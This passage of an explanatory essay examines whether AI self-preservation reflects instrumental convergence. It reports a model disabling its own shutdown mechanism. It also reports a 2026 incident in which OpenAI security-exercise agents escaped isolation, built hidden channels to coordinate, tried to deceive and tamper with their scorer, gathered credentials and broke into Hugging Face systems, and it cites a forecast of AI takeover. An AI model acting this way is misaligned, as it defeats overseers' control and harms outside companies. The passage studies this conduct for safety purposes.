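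The presence of another model also affected self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in about 31% of trials when it had information about another model and in 1% when it didn't. If survival were only a means to finishing the task, the task alone should have led to most of this behaviour. A story about loyal partners seems to have had more influence than the task, although Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team didn't know the reason for the behaviour.

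These experiments give a reason not to count every case of self-preservation as evidence for instrumental convergence. A system that resists shutdown because it has learned a human idea of loyalty may be as hard to switch off as a maximiser, but it would behave differently in other situations. For example, it might give up resources that a maximiser would keep.

### Small tasks and a large attack

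The best-documented case outside a staged experiment began with thousands of small, bounded tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on computer security exercises. Each agent had to use one particular weakness in one program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

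Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

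Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ajeya Cotra*) that an estimated 30 to 40% of these agents' exercises were impossible, because the weakness the agents had to use wasn't serious enough to give access to the data. Within about four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any exercise without doing it, and they could have submitted these answers and stopped.

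They carried on because they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer. Large groups of them spent days trying to deceive or tamper with the scoring process. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had got the answer, so the first method would have succeeded.

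These agents had a bounded goal, "pass this exercise", and kept working because they weren't certain they had reached it. The one-diamond agent buys another furnace for the same reason.

The agents also gathered capabilities that had no definite use. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra says they did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons", and not because they had a specific idea of how each one would help them cheat. For instance, they worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it might be useful to the group in general. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer, and also lists shared infrastructure and login details among their reasons.

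Earlier cheating by AI agents was more direct. An agent that had to write a program might alter the tests so that its program passed. Cotra says such schemes lasted minutes or hours, while these agents worked on projects that lasted days and might have taken weeks. The agents had different exercises, but access, information and freedom of action were useful for nearly all of them, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

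### What the attack can and can't settle about motives

Misread instructions are a poor explanation for the attack itself, because Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised it was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. The agents did misjudge the scorer, but that was a mistake about the facts, not about what OpenAI allowed.

Rewards in training explain more of the agents' behaviour. Cotra, citing OpenAI's report, says that the company had trained agents to work together through an approved channel, and that training also appears to have rewarded some unauthorised communication and attempts to get round controls. An agent with that history might look for other agents out of habit. But training couldn't have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents hadn't attacked Hugging Face in training. Cotra says the agents had learned certain habits and could also work out new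 means for themselves, much as people have some instincts from evolution and also a general ability to plan, which they can use to become a senator or make a million dollars.

Their generosity towards each other fits the simple argument less well. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others useful information. An agent whose only goal was to pass its own exercise would have no reason to do so. Many of the volunteers already expected to fail, so they had little to lose, and some agents backed out when the benefit to the group seemed too small. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help "peers". The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the agents might have shared rewards in earlier training. If so, they would have learned to pursue the group's success, and acquiring resources for the group would serve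 that goal.

Imitation probably influenced how the agents described what happened. They wrote about sacrifice, honour and fairness, concepts Cotra thinks they learned from human text. Using these words doesn't prove that they had the motives a person would have. Their careful tests of the scorer are better evidence that they were planning, since each test built on the results of earlier ones.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", measured from the cheating of six months earlier. She expects that within another six months leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and that one more jump in ambition and cooperation could motivate them to try. Her forecast is based on one incident, and she points out as a mitigating fact that the agents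 barely thought about people and seldom tried to deceive them. Nearly all their deception was aimed at a scoring program.

A commenter on Cotra's article offered a simpler description: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding information became useful for doing so. This makes the agents sound less rebellious, but it still describes instrumental convergence. It also explains less well than Cotra's account why the agents gathered general capabilities, unless "the task" includes helping every other agent.

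More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, but this doesn't show that almost any agent would have done the same. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most never reached the board. Those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat. At least one agent that found the board judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

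The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work. They relied heavily on AI models to read the records, including one model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. Commenters on LessWrong objected to the report's narrow scope and to OpenAI's influence over it.

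An experiment could distinguish between some of the remaining explanations. If agents behaved the same way when every exercise was possible, the impossible tasks would not be the cause. If they attacked other companies during impossible tasks in law or biology, the security setting would matter less. Cotra already doubts that the setting was the main cause, because OpenAI also reported an agent that escaped its controls during a biology task for which it lacked a working tool. But the model that did most of the work was an internal one that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. The investigators couldn't run it, so they couldn't test how it would behave on different tasks.
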